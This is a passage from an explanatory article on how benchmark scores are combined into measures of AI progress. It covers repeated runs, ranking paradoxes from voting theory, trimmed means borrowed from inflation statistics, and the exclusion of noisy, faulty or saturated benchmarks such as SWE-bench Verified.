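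The same formula applies to repeated runs of one benchmark. They all use the same problems, so they share whatever error comes from that particular selection. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this on a coding benchmark. If the aim is to estimate how a model would do on new problems of the same kind, the variance after *R* runs is proportional to

σ_b² + μ_w/*R*

Here σ_b² is the variation between problems and μ_w is the average variation between runs on the same problem. Repeating the runs, however many times, can therefore divide the variance by at most 1 + μ_w/σ_b². This limit was 1.34 for the median model, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 between runs, and 1.71 for the model with the highest limit. Repetition could narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

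This ceiling does not apply when the aim is only to measure the score on the existing problems. Enough runs will make that score as repeatable as needed, but it may still predict results on the next set poorly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every rerun gives identical answers. More runs then add no information, but a statistical test that assumes they are independent will show ever greater certainty. Repetition makes most sense for small benchmarks whose results vary between runs. In autumn 2025, Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ten times and the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro once.

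### How a new model can reverse the order of two others

A composite can also be unstable without any noise. Suppose model X beats model Y on three of five benchmarks, and Y beats X on the other two. A third model, Z, is then added. It comes last on the three benchmarks where X leads, and between Y and X on the other two. If the composite is each model's average rank, adding Z moves Y ahead of X, because X's average rank worsens from 1.4 to 1.8 while Y's stays at 1.6.

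| Model | Mean win rate without Z | Mean win rate with Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | 70% |
| Z | – | 20% |

Y overtakes X, although neither model has changed and X still beats Y on three benchmarks. Y gains because it beats Z on every benchmark, while X loses to Z on two.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, trace this problem to a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. They treat the tasks in a suite as voters and the models as candidates. With at least three of each, no rule that relies only on each task's ranking can meet all of these conditions:

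- No single task dictates the overall order.
- A model that is ahead of another on every task is also ahead overall.
- The order of two models does not depend on which other models are in the comparison.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

The mean win rate meets the first two conditions but not the third. In March 2025, Stanford's HELM switched from the mean win rate to the mean score for its new general leaderboard. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) gives two reasons for the switch: the win rate depends on the set of models, and small differences in score can invert ranks.

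Arrow's theorem does not apply to a mean of raw scores, because the mean uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. Adding model Z to the table cannot change the averages of models X and Y. However, the designer has to decide how gaps on different benchmarks compare, and min-max scaling makes each model's score depend on the other models again.

### The trade-off between diversity and stability

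Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores or show how large the problem is in practice. Zhang and Hardt therefore defined two measures and applied them to seven suites that average scores and eleven that use win rates.

Diversity is how much the ranking of models differs from task to task. It runs from 0, when every task produces the same ranking, to 1, when there is no agreement among the rankings. Sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that an "irrelevant" change to the suite can cause. For win rates, the irrelevant change is adding weaker models to a comparison of the top 20%. For averages, it is replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order.

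More diverse suites were also more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that could switch places was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. The win-rate correlation may be lower because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, with six tasks ranging from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst-case change reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. GLUE, an older suite of nine fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and only 11% of its pairs could switch order. Even so, one model on GLUE could move by 72% of the length of the ranking.

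How worrying this is depends on whether the changes are irrelevant. In an average, shrinking the gaps between models' scores on a task to a tenth has the same effect on the ranking as cutting the task's weight to a tenth. The main experiment allowed cuts to a hundredth or less, which practically removes a task, and searched for the combination that changed the ranking most. Few designers would call such changes trivial. But even when no task could lose more than half its weight, the worst case on the Open LLM Leaderboard reversed 13% of the pairs of models and moved one of the 100 models by about 45 places.

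Sensitivity in this sense concerns rankings, so a suite can pass the test perfectly even if its trend can change a lot with the weights. All eight invented benchmarks put the three models in the same order, so their diversity is zero and no set of positive weights can change the ranking. But if some benchmarks may count up to twice as much as others, progress in the second year can look anywhere from 1% slower to 67% faster than in the first.

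### When rankings can be combined consistently

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that Arrow's theorem is too demanding because it requires a rule to work for every conceivable combination of rankings, whereas real evaluation results have structure. The paper studies pairwise majority, which ranks one model above another if it does better on more criteria than it does worse on. Other models don't affect that comparison, but the results can form a cycle in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

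HELM's results for the formal logic questions in MMLU contain a cycle, in which each of three models beats the next on two of three criteria. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A search across combinations of criteria found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks instead avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others.

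Gordienko and colleagues identify three kinds of structure, each of which guarantees an order without cycles:

- Single-peaked rankings: the models fit along a line, for instance by size, so that each criterion has one best point and ranks fall with distance from it on either side.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and each criterion places one group entirely above the other.
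- Distance-restricted rankings: any two criteria disagree on the order of at most one pair of models.

The first two guarantees also require an odd number of criteria. When one of the guarantees applies, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement that it work for every possible combination of rankings.

Gordienko and colleagues then checked 3,486 combinations of models and criteria on MMLU. In 46.5% of them, at least one kind of structure was present in every subject. Rankings were single-peaked throughout in 99% of the combinations that used only accuracy measures, but in 33% of those that included speed or length. The accuracy measures are close variants that differ in how strictly they treat extra text and formatting, so their agreement is to be expected.

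The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for pairwise majority to produce a consistent ranking. On OpenML, a collection of datasets for testing machine-learning methods, only four of 80 datasets met any of the conditions, but pairwise majority produced such a ranking on 40.

This is a good answer to the claim that consistent rankings are impossible, but it is compatible with Zhang and Hardt's trade-off, since consistency is easiest where the criteria largely agree. The experiments treat different measures of performance, rather than different benchmarks, as the voters, so they don't establish how often a broad suite would qualify. A more basic limit for measuring progress is that pairwise majority ranks the Late model above the Middle one without showing by how much.

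### Harmful instability and real change

Zhang and Hardt built the most stable suite in their comparison from random numbers. They gave 100 imaginary models random scores on one task and copied the task 100 times. Reweighting the copies could not change the ranking, even though the ranking was meaningless.

A measure of progress has to change when capability changes, so its noise matters only relative to the size of that change. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A 12-point gain stands out clearly from that noise, but a 2-point gain does not.

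Models that haven't changed provide the cleanest check of a score's stability. If someone reruns an old model under the same settings and gets a different score, the difference comes from the measurement. A revised score for an old model also reflects a change in the measurement, although the change may be an improvement.

Failures of robustness and prediction are harder to interpret because real progress can cause both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the statistical model behind the ECI, lists detecting sudden accelerations among the model's uses. An index that smoothed away every departure from its past trend could not detect them.

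Benchmark G's jump from 10% to 40% makes the invented composite depend on one benchmark and makes any forecast based on the first year inaccurate. An evaluator could test the Middle and Late models on fresh problems of the same kind, using the same harness and several runs for each. If the gap disappeared, the jump probably came from leaked problems or a change in the test conditions. If the gap remained, the Late model would be much better at whatever G measures, and the composite should rise by an amount that depends on how much weight that skill should have.

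## Trimmed means and medians

In the invented example, whether progress sped up or slowed down depends on one benchmark, G. Trimming, a standard remedy for such dependence, drops the highest and lowest values by rank, so the analyst doesn't have to pick which benchmarks to leave out. Economists have measured inflation this way for decades, and machine-learning researchers adopted a version of the method in 2021. When applied to capability trends, however, trimming can turn a speed-up into a slowdown, depending on what the analyst trims.

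### How trimming works

Put *n* values in order from the lowest, *x*₍₁₎, to the highest, *x*₍ₙ₎, and drop *k* of them at each end. The trimmed mean is

*T* = (*x*₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + *x*₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (*n* − 2*k*)

With *k* = 0, this is the ordinary mean. The interquartile mean (IQM) sets *k* to a quarter of *n*, rounded down, so it averages roughly the middle half of the values. Trimming as much as possible gives the median, which is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if *n* is even.

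The Late model's eight scores, in order, are 15, 40, 52, 72, 82, 91, 95 and 96. The IQM drops the two lowest and two highest and averages the other four, which gives 74.3. The median is halfway between 72 and 82, at 77.0. The plain mean is 67.9.

A trimmed mean that drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest scores stays within the range of the sound scores as long as no more than *k* scores are wrong, however large the errors. If one more score is wrong in the same direction, the result can fall outside that range. With eight benchmarks, *k* is zero for the plain mean, two for the interquartile mean (IQM) and three for the median.

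The drawback of this protection is that each score left after trimming counts for more. In an IQM of eight benchmarks, for example, each remaining score has a weight of a quarter instead of an eighth. The median depends on only one or two scores, which makes it sensitive to noise in them.

### How trimming came to machine learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) made the IQM common in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers often test these programs on dozens of old Atari video games and put the results on a common scale with no upper limit, where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

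Two algorithms scored above 50 on the game James Bond, which means their margin over random play was more than 50 times the human one. In a suite of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as going from random play to human level on all 55.

To avoid this, many researchers reported the median score across games instead. But only the middle one or two scores determine the median, so an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it. The median also varies a lot from one set of runs to another. Most papers used three to ten runs per game because each run requires training the program from scratch, and five runs on each of 50 games take more than 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor.

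Agarwal and colleagues measured how much the results still depend on luck. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games that allows only two to three hours of play per game, and then drew small random samples from those runs. The median needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. Using the median to detect a 25% advantage of one algorithm over another took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% advantage took 100. The IQM had much narrower error bars and needed far fewer runs.

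Small samples also biased the median. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's lead over one of its rivals.

The choice of average also affected rankings. On the 55-game suite, some algorithms changed places between the median and the IQM, and others did when Agarwal and colleagues measured the average shortfall from human level, which ignores everything above a score of 1. Recent algorithms typically had higher medians and IQMs than earlier ones, but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

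This version of the IQM pools the runs from all the games before trimming. With 26 games and ten runs each, there are 260 scores, and the IQM drops the 65 lowest and the 65 highest, whichever games they come from. A game can lose three of its runs and keep the other seven. A capability suite usually has one published score per benchmark, so the same formula can only drop whole benchmarks.

The narrow error bars don't carry over either. Agarwal and colleagues got them by resampling training runs on a fixed set of games, so the error bars show how repeatable a result is on those games, but not whether it would hold on others. *Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*, evaluma's tutorial for a software package that computes both kinds of trimmed mean, calls this a separate question that neither kind answers.

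### What trimming can hide

An extreme result may be the most important thing to know about a system. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection with results from DQN, a widely used learning algorithm. In a simulated landing task, some of the programs DQN trained flew away instead of landing. In another task, a few learned to jump off a cliff immediately every time.

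Such failures are rare and easy to miss. On a third task, about 5% of training runs ended very badly, so a sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing none of them. Even if the sample contains one, the IQM drops it. Patterson and colleagues say that removing such runs amounts to ignoring the algorithm's shortcomings.

The interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of scores, is a sensible way to average over many Atari games when comparing algorithms from the same period. Some games, such as Pong, are nearly trivial, and others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are nearly impossible, and both kinds can distort a comparison. Over several years, dropping the extremes becomes a drawback, because later progress is likely to show up on the tasks that are nearly impossible today.

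The evaluma tutorial includes a case from 2026 in which trimming changes the ranking of 14 image models on GeoBenchV2, a benchmark of 19 collections of satellite and aerial images. A version of DINOv3, trained on ordinary photographs, rises from sixth place by the plain mean to third by the interquartile mean (IQM). A version of Satlas, trained on satellite images, falls from fourth to seventh. The top two places do not change.

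The change in rank comes from small differences in score. DINOv3 and Satlas have nearly equal plain means, 0.503 and 0.504, and their IQMs are 0.542 and 0.530. According to the tutorial, DINOv3 does poorly on a few tasks with multispectral images, which record light in more bands than an ordinary photograph, and Satlas does well on those tasks. The tutorial treats the higher IQM as a better measure of DINOv3's general ability, but the trimmed tasks are the relevant ones for someone who works with multispectral images.

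Trimming can also remove different tasks for different models. The tutorial gives an artificial example in which model A is excellent on three of eight datasets and weak on the rest, and model B is the other way round. On two of those three datasets, the IQM drops A's best scores and B's worst ones. A's average falls from 0.618 to 0.552 and B's rises from 0.567 to 0.645, so B overtakes A. Two trimmed means can therefore differ partly because they cover different tasks.

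A method can also have a clear lead in the IQM without usually beating its rival. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) uses the protocol of Agarwal and colleagues to compare methods for exploring simulated environments. For the share of the space covered, AdaGoal has an IQM of 0.787 and DISCOVER has 0.742, with error bars far apart. Yet a run of AdaGoal has only a 51% chance of scoring higher than a run of DISCOVER in the same environment. AdaGoal's lead presumably comes from winning by larger margins. The IQM is useful here because it takes margins into account, but it cannot show how widespread an advantage is.

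### Trimming scores or trimming changes

An analyst measuring progress between two dates can trim before or after taking the difference in scores. Trimming levels means computing the trimmed mean of each model's scores and subtracting the earlier model's from the later model's. Trimming changes means computing the gain on each benchmark and then taking the trimmed mean of the gains. The two methods give the same result with a plain mean, but usually not with a trimmed mean or a median.

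For the invented scores, the three models have IQMs of 46.3, 61.8 and 74.3. The gains on the eight benchmarks, from smallest to largest, are 1, 3, 5, 7, 14, 15, 15 and 18 points in the first year and 1, 3, 7, 12, 13, 14, 17 and 30 in the second.

| Method | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Year 2 compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 9.8 | 12.1 | 24% faster |
| IQM of levels | 15.5 | 12.5 | 19% slower |
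| IQM of changes | 10.3 | 11.5 | 12% faster |
| Median of levels | 16.5 | 13.0 | 21% slower |
| Median of changes | 10.5 | 12.5 | 19% faster |

The IQM of levels shows a slowdown because of the benchmarks that trimming removes. The eight benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for all three models, so the IQM always drops the two with the highest scores, A and B, and the two with the lowest, G and H, and averages the other four. This excludes the gains on G and H, which together were 6 points in the first year and 43 in the second.

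This will often happen with real suites. The best models have only begun to solve the hardest benchmarks, so a new model has the most room to improve on them. Trimming levels excludes those gains until the benchmark's score reaches the middle of the suite, and it gives more weight to benchmarks in the steep part of their S-curves. As a result, the IQM of levels rises by 28.0 points over the two years, while the plain mean rises by 21.9.

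Trimming the yearly changes removes a different set of benchmarks each year. In the first year, it drops the small gains on A and H, the large gain on E, and one of the two 15-point gains on D and F. In the second, it drops A and B at the low end and F and G at the high end. Trimming therefore keeps G's 5-point gain from the first year but drops its 30-point gain from the second. Progress still appears to speed up because H gained 13 points in the second year, which put it near the middle.

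The amount of trimming also matters. If the analyst drops one score at each end instead of two, the trimmed mean of the levels rises by 12.3 and then 13.8, so the slowdown becomes a speed-up. Trimming the changes in the same way gives gains of 9.8 and 11.0. In this example, trimming the changes consistently produces a speed-up, but trimming the levels does not. With other scores, the reverse could be true.

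Unlike trimmed levels, trimmed changes also depend on how often someone measures. The two trimmed yearly gains add up to 21.8 points, but an analyst who skips the Middle model and trims the two-year gains directly gets 23.5. Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a trend built from trimmed changes will partly reflect the release schedule.

#### The effect of a faulty score

Suppose the harness cuts off the Middle model's long answers on benchmark C, so that it scores 34% instead of 84%. The model's plain mean falls by 6.3 points, but its IQM falls by 12.5, from 61.8 to 49.3, so trimming score levels doubles the error. The 34% isn't extreme enough to be trimmed, since the model's scores range from 2% to 95%. It stays in the average, where each score counts twice as much as in the plain mean.

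The same error is easy to recognise among the changes, because benchmark C appears to drop by 36 points in a year when every other benchmark rises. Trimming removes this false drop but keeps a small gain that would otherwise have been trimmed, so the first-year gain comes out at 7.5 instead of 10.3. The plain mean is off by more than twice as much, with its first-year gain falling from 9.8 to 3.5.

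An analyst who wants to guard against faulty scores should therefore trim changes. However, the 30-point gain on G also looks extreme, and it may be real.

### How economists trim inflation

No published study appears to compare trimmed and untrimmed trends in AI capability directly. The nearest well-tested case is inflation, where economists trim price changes rather than price levels. An analyst drops bread in a month when its price moves unusually far compared with other prices, not because bread is much cheaper than a car.

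*Measuring Core Inflation* (Bryan and Cecchetti, 1994) justifies trimmed means and medians with a simple model of how firms set prices. At the start of a period, every firm raises its price in line with the general trend. Each firm then faces its own shock, such as a bad harvest, and changes its price again only if the shock is large enough to be worth the cost. Most prices therefore follow the trend, and a minority move much more or much less. If the large shocks mostly push in one direction, they temporarily pull the average away from the trend, but the middle of the distribution stays close to it. The argument assumes that firms have fully adjusted to one set of shocks before the next arrives.

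Bryan and Cecchetti tested the idea on 36 components of the US consumer price index from February 1967 to December 1992. Each month they sorted the components by price change and weighted them by share of household spending. They then computed a weighted median and a trimmed mean that kept the central 85% of spending. They chose 85% because it gave the smoothest monthly series of any trimmed mean. The standard deviation of the trimmed mean was 2.86 points, compared with 3.79 for the full index.

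A smooth series isn't necessarily informative, so they also compared forecasts. They fitted a simple rule to data up to the end of 1979 and used it to predict average inflation from 1980 onwards. The typical errors, in percentage points a year, were as follows:

| Forecast based on | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prices | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.82 |
| Prices without food and energy | 2.58 | 3.41 | 4.25 |
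| Weighted median | 2.08 | 2.80 | 3.49 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.21 | 2.99 | 3.74 |

The median reduced the error by 8 to 9% compared with the full index, and the trimmed mean reduced it by 2 to 3%. These improvements were modest, and the errors were still large relative to the inflation being predicted, which averaged just over 4%. A second test, covering the whole period, projected the past year's inflation forward. In that test the full index gave the most accurate forecasts one year ahead, but the median and the trimmed mean were better at two years and beyond.

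Trimming also introduced a small bias. Inflation averaged 5.67% a year by the full index, 5.64% by the median and 5.56% by the trimmed mean. The gap of 0.11 percentage points between the trimmed mean and the full index is negligible in any one year, but over the 26 years it adds up to about 3% of the price level. *PCE Inflation and Core Inflation* (Smith, 2006) also deals with this bias, which arises whenever two measures have different long-run averages.

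#### The official measures and how they have performed

Two regional branches of the US central bank publish measures of this kind. The Cleveland Fed trims consumer price changes by cutting 8% of spending weight from each end, as its *Forecasting Inflation?* explains, and it also publishes medians. The Dallas Fed trims a broader index, of personal consumption expenditure. It drops the categories with the lowest price changes, up to 24% of spending, and those with the highest, up to 31%.

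Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith (2025), in *Extending the Range of Robust PCE Inflation Measures*, evaluated the trimmed mean and median measures of consumption-expenditure inflation, using 182 spending categories and data from 1970 to 2024. They compared each month's figure with the trend that became visible afterwards. Both measures did clearly better than core inflation, which always leaves out food and energy. Core inflation's typical error was 21% to 65% higher.

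Ocampo and colleagues found no single best amount of trimming. Dropping 76% of spending predicted the future trend most accurately over the whole period, but in the data since 2000 the best figure was 52%. Many other cuts did about equally well on average, with no statistically meaningful differences between them. Yet in any given month these measures typically disagreed by half a percentage point to a full point of inflation. An earlier paper on consumer prices, *Trimmed Mean Inflation Statistics*, had favoured the median in its forecasts, but Ocampo and colleagues see no grounds for selecting a single series.

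Trimmed measures were also slow to respond when the trend changed. Between March 2020 and February 2021, just before US inflation surged, the median fell from 2.5% to 2.0% and the trimmed mean hardly moved. Overall inflation peaked in June 2022, but both measures stayed high for about another ten months. They estimated the current trend much better than the future one. Even the best trimmed mean had at least twice as much error for the future trend as for the current one.

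Ocampo and colleagues got better results by reporting the whole range of equally good trims. The midpoint of that range had a 15% lower error than the best single trim, and the range began to fall one month after the peak. An analyst of AI benchmarks could easily do the same by publishing the trend under several degrees of trimming. In the invented example, this would show that the slowdown in the levels disappears with lighter trimming.

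### Why benchmarks are a harder case

Trimming works for prices because there are many prices and most large movements in them are short-lived. Benchmark suites often have few components, and large movements in their scores usually last.

In a small suite, removing one benchmark can reverse the trend in a trimmed mean, as the invented example shows. Removing benchmark A, where the models have almost nothing left to gain, leaves seven benchmarks. A quarter of seven, rounded down, is one, so the IQM now drops one score at each end instead of two. The gains in the levels change from 15.5 and 12.5 to 13.4 and 16.0, which turns the slowdown into a speed-up. Some of this comes from rounding. Dropping exactly 1.75 benchmarks at each end, by giving the borderline ones a reduced weight, produces gains of 15.1 and 14.9, so removing a benchmark whose scores hardly changed still erases almost all of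 the slowdown.

Inflation measures face this problem less. With 182 categories, one more or less makes little difference, and a measure can discard half and still have dozens left. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine benchmarks, and dropping two at each end would leave five.

The set of trimmed prices also changes somewhat over time. In an earlier draft, Ocampo and colleagues report that food and fuel were the categories most often left out, but that every category entered the trimmed mean at some point. Saturated benchmark scores, by contrast, have almost no room to rise, so their changes will be among the smallest year after year and trimming will nearly always remove them. Removing them does little harm in itself, but it uses up part of the low-end trim that might otherwise have removed faulty scores.

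#### Short-lived shocks and lasting gains

Bryan and Cecchetti checked how long disturbances in prices lasted. Price changes over a single month were often lopsided, with a few very large movements on one side. Over three years, the lopsidedness almost disappeared as large movements in both directions roughly cancelled out, so a trimmed mean could discard these large movements and still come within 0.11 points of average inflation.

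Some disturbances in benchmark scores are temporary. For example, a connection error or a badly set token limit lowers one score until the model is retested under proper conditions. Trimming extreme score changes works well for such faults.

Once a new model can solve a type of problem, its successors normally can too, so a large rise on a benchmark is rarely followed by a large fall. If the analyst trims the rise in the year it happens, an index built by adding up trimmed changes will permanently leave it out.

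In an extreme but simple example, a suite has eight benchmarks, and the best model at first scores 10% on each. Every year, a new model raises the score on one more benchmark to 90%, and the other scores stay the same.

| Benchmarks mastered | Plain mean | IQM of levels | Index built from the IQM of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
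| 4 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 6 | 70 | 90 | 10 |
| 7 | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 8 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

The plain mean rises by 10 points a year. The IQM of levels reaches the correct final value, but it stays flat for two years, rises at twice the mean's rate for four, and then stays flat for two more. The index of trimmed changes stays at 10 for all eight years because each year trimming removes the one benchmark that improved, even though the models have mastered the entire suite by the end.

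Real benchmark scores rise more gradually, and their rises overlap more. In the original invented example, the trimmed changes add up to almost the same gain as the plain mean, because the large and small gains that trimming drops happen to balance. But some scores do rise abruptly, as on FrontierMath Tier 4. In a yearly suite made up mostly of benchmarks that rose more slowly, trimming would probably have removed most of that rise.

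Bryan and Cecchetti's test would not reveal the problem. In the extreme case, gains are completely lopsided in any single year but perfectly even over eight years, as with prices. They even out because every benchmark rose at some point, not because any of them reversed. Comparing long-run averages is a better check. Trimmed inflation was 0.11 points too low in a series that averaged 5.67, while the trimmed index here shows no gain when the true gain is 10 points a year.

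Economists can also judge a trimmed inflation measure by comparing it with later overall inflation. The plain mean of a benchmark suite is a much weaker standard for judging trimmed scores, because it depends on which benchmarks the suite includes and how many of them models have saturated. If trimmed and untrimmed trends disagree, a few more years of scores may not show which was right.

The deepest objection to trimming, according to EconSnapshot's *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean* (2026), is that an outlier may be the start of a trend. EconSnapshot disputes this for prices, citing Bryan's rule that "every price is idiosyncratic". A rise in the price of eggs, for example, usually has causes specific to eggs. The objection is much stronger for benchmarks, because a method that helps a model with one kind of hard problem often helps with others later. Trimming would then delay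 the first sign of an acceleration.

Trimmed changes are therefore more useful for finding suspicious scores than as a headline measure of progress. If the plain mean rises much faster than the trimmed one, a few benchmarks account for the gap, and an evaluator should retest those first.

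## Leaving out benchmarks that are noisy, broken or saturated

Analysts who exclude benchmarks or tasks by name, instead of trimming by rank, usually give one of four reasons: the scores are noisy, the tasks are faulty, the best models have saturated the benchmark, or scores have risen because of something specific to that benchmark, such as leaked answers. Each reason justifies a different remedy, and each remedy tends to remove a different part of the trend, as the invented example shows.

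| Left out | Possible reason | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Year 2 compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.8 | 12.1 | 24% faster |
| A, B, C and H | Small differences between models, easily lost in noise | 13.3 | 18.3 | 38% faster |
| A, B and C | Saturated: the Late model scores above 90% | 10.8 | 17.2 | 59% faster |
| G and H | Too hard: the Middle model scores 10% or less | 12.0 | 9.0 | 25% slower |
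| G | Suspicious jump, perhaps a leak | 10.4 | 9.6 | 8% slower |

An analyst could defend any of these choices.

### Noise

Random noise is the weakest reason to exclude a benchmark, because an evaluator can often reduce it by measuring again. The most detailed study of the question, *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, examined 30 benchmarks and 375 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to find which benchmarks help developers decide how to train a large model. A developer choosing between two training datasets often trains a small model on each and uses the better dataset for the large model. This works only if the benchmark ranks the small models in the same order as large models trained on the same datasets.

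They define two quantities for each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / mean of those scores

The signal is the difference in scores between models trained with similar amounts of computing. The noise is estimated from checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved at intervals towards the end of its training. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same ability, so differences between their scores are mostly noise. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores for the last 30 checkpoints of a small model varied by up to 1.7 percentage points.

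Heineman and colleagues then tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how well it guides decisions between training datasets. Using models trained on 25 datasets, they measured how often small models' scores ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as larger models' scores did. Across benchmarks, this share had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, while neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. They also fitted a curve, called a scaling law, to the scores of smaller models and used it to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters. Prediction errors were larger on benchmarks where the large model's score was noisier, with a correlation of 0.65.

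One study ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and added them to a new suite one at a time, starting with the highest. A suite of only 16 subjects had a higher ratio than all 57 together and improved the accuracy of decisions by 2.6%. On AutoBencher, a machine-written benchmark, using only six subtasks improved it by 5%. Leaving out the other subtasks also made the scores that the study's scaling law had to predict less noisy. The suite sizes seem to have been chosen after seeing the results for every size, so the benefit for new models may be smaller.

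A low ratio may also indicate faulty questions, but the evidence is weak. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. If the two lists were unrelated, they would share about seven subjects.

Two methods that keep every benchmark in the suite also helped. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised the accuracy of decisions based on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. In another experiment, scoring models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by whether they got it right, raised decision accuracy on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 51% to 90%.

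*Signal and Noise* deals with training decisions, and applying its filter to a trend over several years would introduce a bias. A wide spread of scores among models of similar cost shows that a benchmark can tell better models from worse ones, but the spread among models released years apart is the progress that the trend is meant to measure. If noise is the same number of points on every benchmark, choosing the benchmarks with the highest signal-to-noise ratios means choosing those on which scores rose most. In the invented example, these are D, E, F and G, and keeping only them raises the two-year gain from 21.9 points to 31.5.

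#### Uneven performance inside a benchmark

A benchmark's average can also mislead because it covers several topics on which a model does unequally well. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of this called Harmony. They group the questions by how similarly a model responds to them, treat each group as a topic, and compute

Harmony = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

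Here *k* is the number of topics and each *p* is a topic's share of the questions, reduced if the model's accuracy on that topic is far from the model's average accuracy. After this reduction, the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. Harmony is 1 when all topics have equal shares and close to 0 when one topic has nearly all of the total.

One study computed Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models, then removed questions that were too similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research. The procedure may explain part of this difference, because it removed between 5% and 50% of the questions, and removed the most from benchmarks with the lowest Harmony.

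Low Harmony alone is a poor reason to exclude a benchmark. Suppose one of three topics makes up 80% of the questions and the other two 10% each, and a model is equally accurate on all three. Harmony is only 0.58, even though the average equals the model's accuracy on every topic. With three equally large topics and accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30%, Harmony is 0.98 despite these large differences, because the penalty for distance from the average adjusts to the spread of the accuracies.

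Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting Harmony beside accuracy as a diagnostic, and don't propose their pruning as a way to build benchmarks. Tracking trends with a pruned benchmark is also difficult because evenness depends on the model. Larger models performed less evenly than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. A benchmark pruned to suit one generation of models may be unbalanced for the next.

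### Faulty tasks

Repeated runs don't help when the answer key is wrong. The evaluator has to repair or remove the faulty tasks and rescore every model, old and new. In the simplest case, a share *f* of the tasks rejects every answer, and a model solves a share *s* of the sound ones:

observed score = (1 − *f*) × *s*

Removing the faulty tasks multiplies every score, and every gain, by 1/(1 − *f*). The ranking and the relative pace of progress in different years stay the same. But the larger gains give the benchmark more effective weight in a composite, so the composite's trend can change.

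Judging by the published results, Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath fits this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems across all four tiers and removed 12, together 42% of the original collection, leaving 338 problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports higher scores across the board and similar rankings. Because Epoch repaired more than nine in ten of the faulty problems, the corrected benchmark still covers nearly the same material.

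#### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Faults in coding benchmarks are less uniform. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description didn't include.

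The 59.4% figure applies to the audited problems, which were the hard ones. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, though there may be more among the unaudited problems. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so part of the apparent slowdown may reflect this ceiling.

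OpenAI published no scores with the 82 problems removed, and the effect of removing them depends on how many a model had passed. A model that scored 80.9% and failed all 82 would rise to 96.8%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a model that scored 80.9% had passed 31 of the 82, its new score would be about 89%.

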